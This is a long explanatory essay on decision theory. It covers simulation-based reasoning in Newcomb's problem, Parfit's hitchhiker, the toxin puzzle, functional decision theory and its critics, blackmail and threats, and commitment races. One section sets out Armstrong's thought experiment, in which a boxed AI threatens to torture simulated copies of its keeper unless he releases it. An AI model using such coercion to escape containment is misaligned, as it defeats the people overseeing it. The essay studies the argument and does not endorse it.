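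The formula also allows a much worse outcome. If you expect the others always to take both boxes, p is zero, a single vote for one box can't change the majority, and you should take both boxes too. A causal decision theorist who expects her other selves to take both boxes therefore has no reason to change, even though she is probably a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of cases, the policy that is best in advance is one a causal decision theorist can settle on if she assigns credences by a version of the thirders' method, but they allow that there may be other policies she can settle on. A functional decision theorist avoids the bad outcome because she chooses p for all four at once.

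Cooper and colleagues also try to extend the argument to predictors that don't simulate anyone. Perhaps you should identify with anything that is sure to act as you do, whatever goes on inside it. In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to cooperate or defect, and Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time. Each time, Theodora's chance of cooperating depends on Dorothea's as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times in six. Dorothea can therefore count six simulations and one real Dorothea, and give herself a one in seven chance of being real.

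These numbers make the best policy available to her, but it's hard to see them as beliefs about who she is, because Theodora isn't running any simulations and Dorothea may know that. The method also requires the other party's behaviour to change without sudden jumps as the agent's probabilities change. Nozick's rule that the being leaves the box empty for anyone who decides at random creates such a jump. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning the credences always makes the best policy available.

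### When the simulations are the victims

In the cases so far, the simulation has cared about someone else's money. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a threat against the copy itself. Dr. Evil is safe in a fortress on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. A group of philosophers, who never lie, send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the fortress. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil may not care what happens to duplicates, but he can no longer be sure that he isn't one. Elga concludes that he ought to surrender.

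Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) gives this power to a machine. An AI on an isolated computer asks its keeper, Dave, to let it out. It threatens that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years. When Dave is unmoved, the AI adds that it will put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and torture only those that refuse, and it asks how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

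Suppose that there are a million copies, and that Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original. Let H be how bad the torture would be for him and C how bad it would be to release the AI. A copy that agrees releases nothing, so C matters only if he is the real Dave. He should agree if

s × H > (1 − s) × C,

and with a million copies this means that 1,000,000 × H must be greater than C. He should still refuse if releasing the AI would be more than a million times as bad as his own torture, which is possible if it would endanger everyone on Earth.

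For a copy, this is an ordinary threat. The copy answers the demand, the AI observes the answer, and the AI tortures the copy only if it refused. Dave's only unusual problem is that he doesn't know whether the AI can reach him. He can ask what a shopkeeper threatened by a gang would ask, such as whether the AI would really carry out its threat. He can also ask whether the AI could have learned enough about him from a few minutes of typed conversation to make a copy.

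These doubts matter more here than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Dave thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the AI really makes a million copies. His credence that he is a copy is about 0.1% by the halfers' method, but about 99.9% by the thirders' method, because the number of copies outweighs his doubts. An AI facing a thirder could raise the figure further by claiming to make more copies, unless the thirder found each larger claim correspondingly harder to believe. Other people can make copies too. Dr. Evil might have prepared a thousand duplicates of his own, to be tortured if they surrendered. Elga admits he is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

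One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a version in which the AI makes the copies only if the real Dave refuses, and tortures them whatever they answer. A causal decision theorist now has no reason to agree, since agreeing wouldn't prevent the torture if she is a copy, and she won't be tortured if she is real. An evidential decision theorist may still see agreeing as good news. If she and the copies answer alike, her agreement suggests that the real person also agreed, in which case there are no copies and she is safe.

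### Would the simulation be conscious, and would it care?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the way a conscious mind does is conscious. If this is false, the predictor's simulation may behave like you while experiencing nothing. In that case, since you know you have experiences, you would know you are real, and Neal would take both boxes. A functional decision theorist doesn't have to settle whether the simulation is conscious, because it would compute her decision either way.

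*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* identifies another possible weak point, the assumption that a simulation would want to help the real person. The predictor will probably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses. If you wouldn't care about the real person's money once you learned you were the simulation, only the case in which you are real matters, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because you are never sure that you aren't the real person, and your thoughts are almost identical to that person's. You also change from minute to minute, so if you cared only about the exact person you are now, you wouldn't care about your own future either.

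If s is ½, taking one box is better as long as the simulation values each of the real person's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent, so it needs only a little concern for that person. But it also has to believe that the real person exists. Once you know that someone can simulate your thoughts, you have to wonder whether the whole scene is invented, with no real participant and no money. Neal sets this worry aside, though he says it would be a serious one in reality. Dave doesn't have this problem, because the torture he fears is his own.

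### How likely is it that you are the copy?

Elga defends equal credence with the story of Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. Al and the duplicate will wake up with indistinguishable experiences. Suppose the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has nothing to do with the copying, so Al should give heads a probability of 10% when he wakes, and should still do so if he learns that he is the original. Now suppose the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should again give heads a probability of 10%. These probabilities are consistent only if Al thinks he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

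The last step seems to rely on the equality that Elga wants to prove. If Al already thought he was probably the original, waking up would be a sign that the coin had landed heads, because if it had landed tails, the original would still be asleep.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the chances are even. He also imagines a Dr. Evil who makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them. If she gives every number the same probability, each must get zero, although she is certain to have one of the numbers. Weatherson also notes that some philosophers count whatever you know as part of your evidence. On their view, a real person who knows that she has hands may have evidence against being a simulation, even if the simulation feels just as sure that it has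 hands.

In Newcomb's problem, you can accept most of this and still take one box, because s only has to be above 0.1%. To justify taking both boxes on these grounds, you need a reason to think it almost impossible that you are the simulation, and doubting the figure of ½ doesn't give you one. Under Elga's principle, you divide your credence equally only among people with indistinguishable experiences who exist in the same world. The principle doesn't settle how likely it is that anyone has copied you, and it gives no special weight to copies you can merely imagine.

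### An agent that can tell

An agent who wants to take one box in the simulation and both in reality needs a very reliable way of telling which she is in. Suppose her credence s that she is the simulation starts at ½, and she takes a test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not she is the simulation. If the test indicates that she is real, s falls to 1%. That is still ten times the 0.1% threshold, so she should take one box anyway. The test would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time before she should take both.

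Pinching yourself won't show whether you are the simulation, as Aaronson says, because the simulation pinches itself and feels the same thing. Looking for flaws in the room might work better, but the predictor has an obvious reason to remove them. If people could often tell they were in the simulation, the predictor would often forecast one box for someone who then took both. But it is almost always right about people like you, which is evidence that they can't tell.

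Dave would benefit even more from a reliable test of whether he was a copy. Copies that knew they were copies could agree to the AI's demand and escape torture, since their agreement wouldn't release the AI. The real Dave would know he was outside the computer, and he could refuse.

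## Is it a reason to act, or only a reason to have become a certain kind of person?

If you can tell that you are the real person, you can't comply in the hope of influencing a forecast that the predictor has yet to make. Any reason to comply must then survive the knowledge that the predictor has already responded. It helps to separate two claims:

- Before a predictor examines you, it pays to be someone who will comply.
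- After the predictor has responded, you should comply.

Causal decision theorists can accept that being modeled gives you a reason to have a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way, but deny that it gives you a reason for a single act. In Newcomb's problem, they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box before the predictor examines them, but not afterward.

### Paying the driver

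In Newcomb's problem you don't know what the predictor did until you have chosen. In Parfit's hitchhiker you do, because the driver has already brought you out of the desert when you decide whether to pay the $1,000. Topper's driver was right 70% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose instead that the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind still costs you the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she is right about 99% of each kind of person, then on average:

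- People who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
- People who would not pay lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Being someone who would pay is therefore better by $979,010. But once you are at the cash machine in town, you lose $1,000 if you pay and nothing if you walk away.

In this case, even evidential decision theorists refuse to pay after the rescue. You already know that the driver rescued you, so paying can't give you any more evidence that he did. But if you're clever enough, you can work this out while you're still in the desert. You then know that you won't pay, so you can't honestly say that you will, and the driver probably leaves you there.

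### Boxes you can see into

In Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 when you see that both boxes are full. If you then see that both are full, should you leave the $1,000?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's choice again, and the payoffs confirm it.

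| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts that you will comply, and you do | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The predictor forecasts that you will comply, and you don't | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor forecasts that you won't comply | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each amount in the last column is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who would leave the $1,000 get $990,010 on average, and people who would take it get $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in the desert case.

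Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the way the stories are told may explain this, since the hitchhiker story has you picture yourself dying in the desert, while the box story has you picture the money you are leaving behind. The hitchhiker also owes the driver something for saving her life. You can check how much this debt matters to you by imagining that the driver will burn the $1,000 as soon as she gets it. If paying now seems less compelling, your first reaction was partly gratitude, and it is weaker evidence about how to act around predictors than it seemed.

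### Intending to drink the toxin

The passenger in the desert would like to be someone who will pay, but it isn't obvious that she can become one by deciding to. The philosopher Gregory Kavka came across this difficulty while studying deterrence. A threat to retaliate may prevent an attack only if you intend to retaliate, but you may know that retaliating would be pointless after the attack. *Just Imagine* (2023) recounts how he later decided that the same problem affects some unconditional intentions. He presented his example, the toxin puzzle, in 1983.

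A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow. He is very good at telling what people intend. By the time you are due to drink, he will already have paid you or not, and you are free to change your mind.

A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you want to have the intention to drink. But you can see that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, because drinking will only make you ill. If you expect to be rational tomorrow, you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you.

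The billionaire rewards an intention, while the driver and the predictor respond to a prediction of what someone will do. Someone who at midnight sincerely intends to drink the toxin, but loses her nerve at breakfast, would still get the million. A predictor that simulated her reasoning through breakfast would give her nothing, because it rewards her only if she is actually going to drink.

### Can a good disposition make an act rational?

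Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, says that you can form the intention to drink because it will be rational to drink. His argument starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better if they harvested together. The first farmer needs help next week and would have to return it the week after, just before he sells his farm and retires to Florida, when he will have nothing to gain from helping. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. If the first farmer always does what is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely give that assurance, so he harvests alone.

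Gauthier thinks this farmer has the wrong idea of rationality. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on our lives, including the opportunities it opens up. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even when some other act would be better for us at that moment. So on his view, the farmer should return the help, and you should drink the toxin.

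To make this less strange, he imagines that you could convince the billionaire only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. You would surely agree to this for a million dollars. He argues that it must then be even better to make up your mind to drink and avoid the night on the couch. But you have nothing to decide in the morning if you are strapped down. The example shows that it is worth a lot to you to ensure that you will drink. Gauthier's opponents accept this, but they deny that you would have a reason to drink if you woke up free. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

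Gauthier thinks you should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment at all. If you promise to meet someone tomorrow and then remember that you have to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise. But if you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, provided the thing is worth that much to you. The hitchhiker's promise to pay easily passes this test, since she would rather lose $1,000 than die.

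Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), a reply to Gauthier's earlier work, he argues that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it. He adapts an example from Schelling. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that the robber will see that threats won't work on him and soon leave. Taking the drug is rational. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts does no good. On Gauthier's view the burning is rational because it results from a state that it is useful to be in, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

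The robber leaves because of the drug and would leave just as soon if the manuscripts survived, so their destruction is a side effect. The hitchhiker's payment is more closely tied to her rescue. The driver responds to a forecast of the payment itself, and if the driver's forecasts were never wrong, nobody could be rescued without going on to pay. This makes Gauthier's view more plausible for the hitchhiker than for the man with the drug. It doesn't refute Parfit, because by the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine she has already been rescued, and she can keep the $1,000 without undoing that.

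Parfit also asks what you should do when a useful disposition turns harmful. In his example, you are on a desert island with someone who regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make you his slave. You turn yourself into someone who ignores threats, and he can see that you have. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. He later said that you need to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.

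Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved your life some time ago, so it has done you more good than the explosion will do you harm. Even the revised view then implies that you should die rather than hand over a coconut. Gauthier could ask instead whether the disposition is doing you good at the moment you act. You could then rationally hand over the coconut, but the hitchhiker could also rationally keep her money, because the good her trustworthiness did her was in the desert, and at the cash machine it only costs her $1,000.

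### When a causal reasoner changes her rule

Causal decision theorists can get most of what Gauthier wants by changing themselves before a predictor examines them. Suppose that on Monday a causal decision theorist gets one chance to rewrite her decision rule. Two predictors, each right 99% of the time, are each setting up a Newcomb problem for her. One examined her on Sunday and has already filled its opaque box or left it empty. The other will examine her on Tuesday before doing the same. She will choose from both sets of boxes on Wednesday.

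If she becomes a one-boxer, the Tuesday predictor will examine a one-boxer, and the amount she can expect from its boxes rises from $11,000 to $990,000. But the new rule can't affect what the Sunday predictor did, so leaving its $1,000 behind would only lose her money. The best rule by her own standards is therefore to take one box from any predictor that examines her after noon on Monday and both boxes from any that examined her earlier. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she should stop using causal decision theory in future dilemmas and keep using it in any that have already begun.

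On Wednesday she therefore treats two identical pairs of boxes differently. The Sunday predictor may well have foreseen this, in which case its opaque box is empty. If she had changed her rule on Saturday, she could have expected $990,000 from each predictor. The date isn't arbitrary to her, because changing her rule can only affect what happens afterward. But her reason to comply then depends on when she first rewrote her rule, as well as on how well the predictor knows her.

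Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice is unlikely to be true if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. They can also draw on Parfit's reply to Gauthier, who had argued that we would do better if we believed his theory of rationality. Parfit replies that a demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. We would then benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Parfit also borrows Shelly Kagan's point that if the theory you start from is true, any rival it implies you should adopt is false, and if your starting theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter.

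Causal decision theorists can say the same when their theory implies that they should become one-boxers. This answers the charge that they refute themselves, but it is no reason to think their theory is right.

Someone can also become a person who pays without giving up causal decision theory. MacAskill proposes to assess people and acts separately, each by their effects. The right sort of person to be is then one who pays the driver, while the right act in town is to keep the money. He doesn't think this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the person and the act are different things. But if someone at the cash machine asks what to do, the only answer is to keep the money.

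Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, would change what people want instead of how they decide. If each of two psychological twins cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, ordinary causal reasoning favors staying silent. A hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000 has a causal reason to pay, and the driver can see that she has it. Schwarz says that if he were building an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

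### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Functional decision theorists want a theory that doesn't need straps or rewritten rules. In their view, an act is rational now if it would have been rational to bind yourself to it in advance, even if you never had the chance. They therefore treat the Sunday predictor and the Tuesday predictor the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for acting as you would have bound yourself to act, even if you never did so. First, binding yourself takes foresight and may cost money, so it is better not to need it. Second, an evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she would take one box if she couldn't see inside and both if she could. Someone who acts as she would have bound herself to act has no need to avoid the truth. They rely most on the third argument, that functional decision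 theorists get more of what they want. They say you would be glad to hear that your daughter was one, so it would be odd if a different theory were correct.

MacAskill answers that the theory you would want your daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, you would hope she followed a different theory. If you could see what was in her opaque box and she couldn't, you would hope she took both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude worlds that punish people for the theory they follow as unfair, but they don't have an exact definition of a fair problem.

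Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his comments. The theory reached the Journal of Philosophy in 2020, in a paper by Soares and Levinstein. Schwarz objects, much as two-boxers do when asked "Why ain'cha rich?", that functional decision theorists come out ahead only because they get to see more full boxes. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this advantage, but he doesn't think the agent should decide on that basis when the boxes are in front of it.

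Schwarz adds a case in which functional decision theory doesn't even produce the most fortunate kind of person. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has the child and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist with the same father has no child and a better life. A reader objected that the fathers in the line can't all have reasoned this way, since the first had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he meant a case in which the father only probably reasoned as his son does. If the case works, you can't defend functional decision theory simply by saying that you should be the kind of person who does best, because the man's disposition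 makes him miserable and did nothing to bring about his birth.

MacAskill has another worry about judging a choice from an earlier point of view. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski replies that you should use the earlier beliefs to judge policies, and a policy can include responding to what you learn. The policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer beats the policy of always eating avocado, so you choose hummus. In this case, following the best policy is the same as acting on your latest information. The two may differ when a predictor is involved, because what you would do with the information affects what the predictor lets you see.

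### The bomb in the box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which the best policy seems to lead to a terrible act. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left box, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to forecast your choice. If it forecast that you would take the right box, it put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, it left both empty. It left a note saying that it forecast you would take the right box. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. You are the last person in the universe, and no predictor will examine you again.

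Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box, which contains the bomb, because she reasons that if her procedure chose that box, the simulation would have chosen it too and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this is worse than any advice the other two theories give. It breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know for certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you most. Losing $100 is better than burning to death, and you don't need a theory of probability to see that. Schwarz makes the same complaint about the theory's advice to someone whom a blackmailer has asked for $1. She is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it, even if people who follow that advice rarely face blackmail.

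Defenders reply that the bomb is the one losing branch of an excellent policy. Before the predictor makes its forecast, compare two policies:

- If you would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb, you have a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and otherwise you pay nothing.
- If you would pay on seeing a bomb, you almost certainly lose $100.

The first policy is better unless you value your life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. For someone who values it at $10 billion, the risk is equivalent to losing a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar. People who drive across town to save $100 run a far greater risk of death, and nobody calls them irrational. But the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it, while a driver who crashes has no further choice to make.

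The two sides disagree about whether it matters how you came to face a choice. Demski says that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it, and that we should judge a choice by the odds before they got there. By that standard, the bomb story describes something that almost never happens to people who would take the left-hand box. Schwarz thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how it does across a wide range of problems, however they came about, so he counts the bomb fully against functional decision theory. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

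A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that the case also depends on what the predictor showed its simulation. If the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box for free, and so would you. If you then see a bomb, the predictor has made its very rare mistake. The best policy is to take the left-hand box when it is empty and pay for the right-hand box when it isn't, so even functional decision theorists would pay on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an online essay from 2026, avoids this problem by specifying that the predictor forecast what you would do if you saw a bomb.

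That version brings back the possibility that you are the simulation. Suppose the simulation cares only about what happens to the real person. If you are someone who would take the left-hand box, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real you almost never does. If you saw one, you could then be nearly certain, by the thirders' method, that you are the simulation, and taking the bomb would save the real person $100. But someone who would pay the $100 sees a bomb whether she is real or simulated. She should think the two about equally likely, and she would be mad to take the bomb. Each choice therefore makes sense to a person who already expects to make it. And if you are certain that you are real, as MacAskill seems to intend, this reason for taking the bomb disappears.

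Most people who hear about the bomb would pay the $100, which makes Guaranteed Payoffs appealing. But the principle also applies to the hitchhiker in town and the person looking at two full boxes, because both know exactly what situation they are in and what each act would bring them. If the principle is right, the hitchhiker should keep the driver's money and the person with the boxes should take both.

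Gauthier's test would separate these cases. The hitchhiker who pays the driver is still better off than if she had never committed herself, but taking the bomb kills you, and without the commitment you would have lost only $100. He rejects what he calls apocalyptic threats for a similar reason, because the loss from carrying one out would exceed any benefit from the whole policy of making threats, however attractive the threat looks in advance.

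| | Pay the driver in town? | Take the bomb to save $100? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and evidential decision theory | No | No |
| Gauthier's test | Yes | No |
| Functional decision theory | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is hard to defend, though many people will find it the most sensible. Parfit's addition to the coconut story also applies here. Suppose you have a general policy of acting as you would have bound yourself to act, and it once got you out of the desert. The policy has given you all the years since, and if those are worth more than the years you would lose to the bomb, then by Gauthier's test you should take the bomb. The test also applies only to people who have committed themselves. If a predictor examined you before you had heard of its boxes, you gave no assurance and formed no intention, so you have no commitment to honour.

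## When a predictor threatens you, should you comply or refuse?

Someone who does what she would have committed to in advance still has to work out what that is. In Newcomb's problem and the desert case, people who comply do best. When a predictor makes threats, whether it is best to comply depends on how the predictor chooses its victims.

### Blanket and selective threats

Suppose the predictor in the harmful version of Newcomb's problem destroys the $1,000,000 savings of everyone it expects to keep the $1,000, even if it gains nothing by doing so. This is a blanket threat. At 99% accuracy, as before, people who would pay the $1,000 lose $11,000 on average, and people who would keep it lose $990,000.

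Now suppose the predictor only wants your $1,000. It forecasts how you would answer a demand for the money, and it makes the demand only if it expects you to pay. If you surprise it by refusing, it destroys your savings. This is a selective threat. To keep the sums simple, suppose that it never overlooks anyone who would pay. Then:

- People who would pay lose $1,000.
- People who would refuse lose, on average, $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that the predictor threatens them by mistake.

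A predictor that never made mistakes would never threaten refusers, so they would lose nothing. But if it threatens 1% of them by mistake, they lose $10,000 on average, ten times what the payers lose. Refusing is the better policy only if the predictor mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in 1,000.

| Chance that a forecast is wrong | Blanket threat: you would pay | Blanket threat: you would refuse | Selective threat: you would pay | Selective threat: you would refuse |
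|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $101,000 | $900,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01% | $1,100 | $999,900 | $1,000 | $100 |

As the predictor becomes more accurate, the case for complying with the blanket threat gets stronger, because the predictor is more certain to harm those who refuse and spare those who comply. The case for refusing the selective threat also gets stronger, because a selective predictor is more certain never to approach refusers.

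The earlier formula for complying, (a − b) × S > c, covers only the blanket threat. Under a selective threat, someone who would pay receives the demand with probability a and loses c, while someone who would refuse receives it with probability b and loses S. Refusing is therefore the better policy if

b × S < a × c.

When the stake is 1,000 times the cost, b must be less than a thousandth of a.

### Mechanical blackmail

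Yudkowsky and Soares describe a selective threat that they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost him and his victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that will publish the secret unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once he starts the program, even he can't stop it. He doesn't want the secret to come out, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay, and he predicts perfectly. She learns that the program is running from a letter it sends her. Should she pay?

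The victim can't hope that the blackmailer is bluffing, because he has no decision left to make. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. They disagreed about the termite letter, where paying was good news but had no effect on the termites. Here, paying stops the program, so it is both the better act and the better news. The blackmailer can foresee this, which is why he writes to people who reason in these ways. Before he made his forecast, either theorist would have paid up to $1,000 for a way to bind herself to refuse.

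A functional decision theorist refuses to pay. When she imagines her decision procedure producing a refusal, she also imagines the blackmailer foreseeing it and leaving the program switched off. So she compares losing $1,000 if she pays with losing nothing if she refuses. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she will never receive the letter.

When a predictor is accurate, say wrong only 0.01% of the time, causal decision theorists respond to both kinds of threat by doing the opposite of what they would have chosen in advance.

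| | Blanket threat, after the forecast | Selective threat, after the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the smaller average loss | Pay | Refuse |
| Causal decision theory | Keep the money | Pay |
| Evidential decision theory | Pay | Pay |
| Functional decision theory | Pay | Refuse |

Under the blanket threat, the causal decision theorist keeps her money for the same reason she takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist who judged policies by what she knew before the demand would agree with the functional decision theorist in both columns.

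Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Paying costs $1,000, so a functional decision theorist still refuses. She refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that he has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They appear to have meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

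At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing saves you $100 on average but carries a nine in 10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000. Anyone with a modest dislike of risk would rather pay. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, you would also need to see the blackmailer correctly pass over about 3,000 refusers in a row. That would be hard, because he sends those people nothing and you may never find out who they are.

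The error rate at which paying becomes better than refusing depends on the size of the demand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system from its source code has built a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus will activate after a day unless the system pays him $100 million. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy unless the researcher wrongly threatens more than two-thirds of refusers. When the demand is smaller relative to the harm, a lower error rate is enough to make paying better. If a blackmailer threatens $1,000,000 of harm and wrongly threatens 1% of refusers, paying is the cheaper policy for any demand below $10,000.

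If a blackmailer simulates his victims, the person reading his letter may be the simulation. If the simulation refuses to pay, he won't blackmail the real victim. Suppose the reader would normally pay and thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real victim. Refusing would save the real victim $1,000 if she is the simulation, but lose her an extra $999,000 if she is real, so she should pay. Someone who always refuses can reason differently. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, he never writes to the real version of her, so she must be the simulation and should refuse. As with the bomb in the box, each choice makes sense to a person who already expects to make it.

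Soares and Fallenstein add a version in which the researcher copies the system's original source code, and the system then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If the system would rewrite itself to refuse, he can predict this from the old code and won't release the virus. But a system that reasons causally assumes that it can no longer influence what he learns from the old code. If it is sure that he will expect it to pay, it would even give $49 million to avoid a rewrite that made it refuse, because refusing would then cost it $50 million more than paying. A causal reasoner that judges policies instead of acts will refuse in the first version but still pay in this one, unless it also treats its own choice and the researcher's prediction as depending on the same procedure.

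All these calculations treat the blackmailer's behaviour as fixed, but refusals can make blackmail unprofitable. Suppose he demands $1,000, wrongly threatens 1% of refusers, and loses $1,000,000 each time someone he threatens refuses. Any one victim does better to be someone who pays. But if more than one person in eleven would refuse, he loses more through his mistakes than he collects, and he would do better to stop. If many other people will decide as you do, and you count their decisions along with your own, you may have a reason to refuse even though his forecasts aren't accurate enough to justify it for you alone.

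### Who adapts to whom?

Refusing works against a selective threatener because he adapts to his victims. But he could instead commit to running the program on everybody, whatever he predicts. Suppose that he and the victim each choose a policy, and that he makes no errors.

| | He threatens only people he expects to pay | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | You lose $1,000; he gains $1,000 | You lose $1,000; he gains $1,000 |
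| You would refuse | Neither of you gains or loses | You each lose $1,000,000 |

You and a predictor who threatens you are in a game of Chicken. You do better to comply if he is going to threaten everyone, but he does better to leave you alone if you are going to refuse. The side that can't be made to change course wins, so you might commit to ignoring his commitment, and he might commit to ignoring yours. Better forecasting doesn't settle who should give way, because each of you can foresee that the other would yield to a firm enough commitment.

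Why a blanket threatener adopted his policy matters. If it has nothing to do with how people respond, you should comply, just as you would get out of the way of a landslide. If he adopted it because he expected people to give in, a population of refusers might have stopped him. The two kinds may look the same when you meet them, and the second has good reason to pose as the first.

### Commitment races

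In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what can happen when both sides see the advantage of committing first. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and will themselves give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever of them commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

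Committing "first" means fixing your own policy before you learn of the other agent's commitment. It needn't mean committing earlier in time, since two agents who have never met may each be working out what the other will do. An agent that chooses all its policies before updating on any observations has in effect made many commitments at once. If others can follow its reasoning, it can't bluff, and Kokotajlo thinks it will then be under constant pressure to commit before it has thought things through.

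Commitments made in ignorance can be disastrous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

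The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can divide the same gains very differently. If either side could gain at most 10, and every 2 units the first side gains cost the second side 1, the Nash solution gives the first side 10 and the second side 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If the first side commits to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each may sincerely believe it is asking only for its fair share, yet their commitments lock them into a war when they meet years later.

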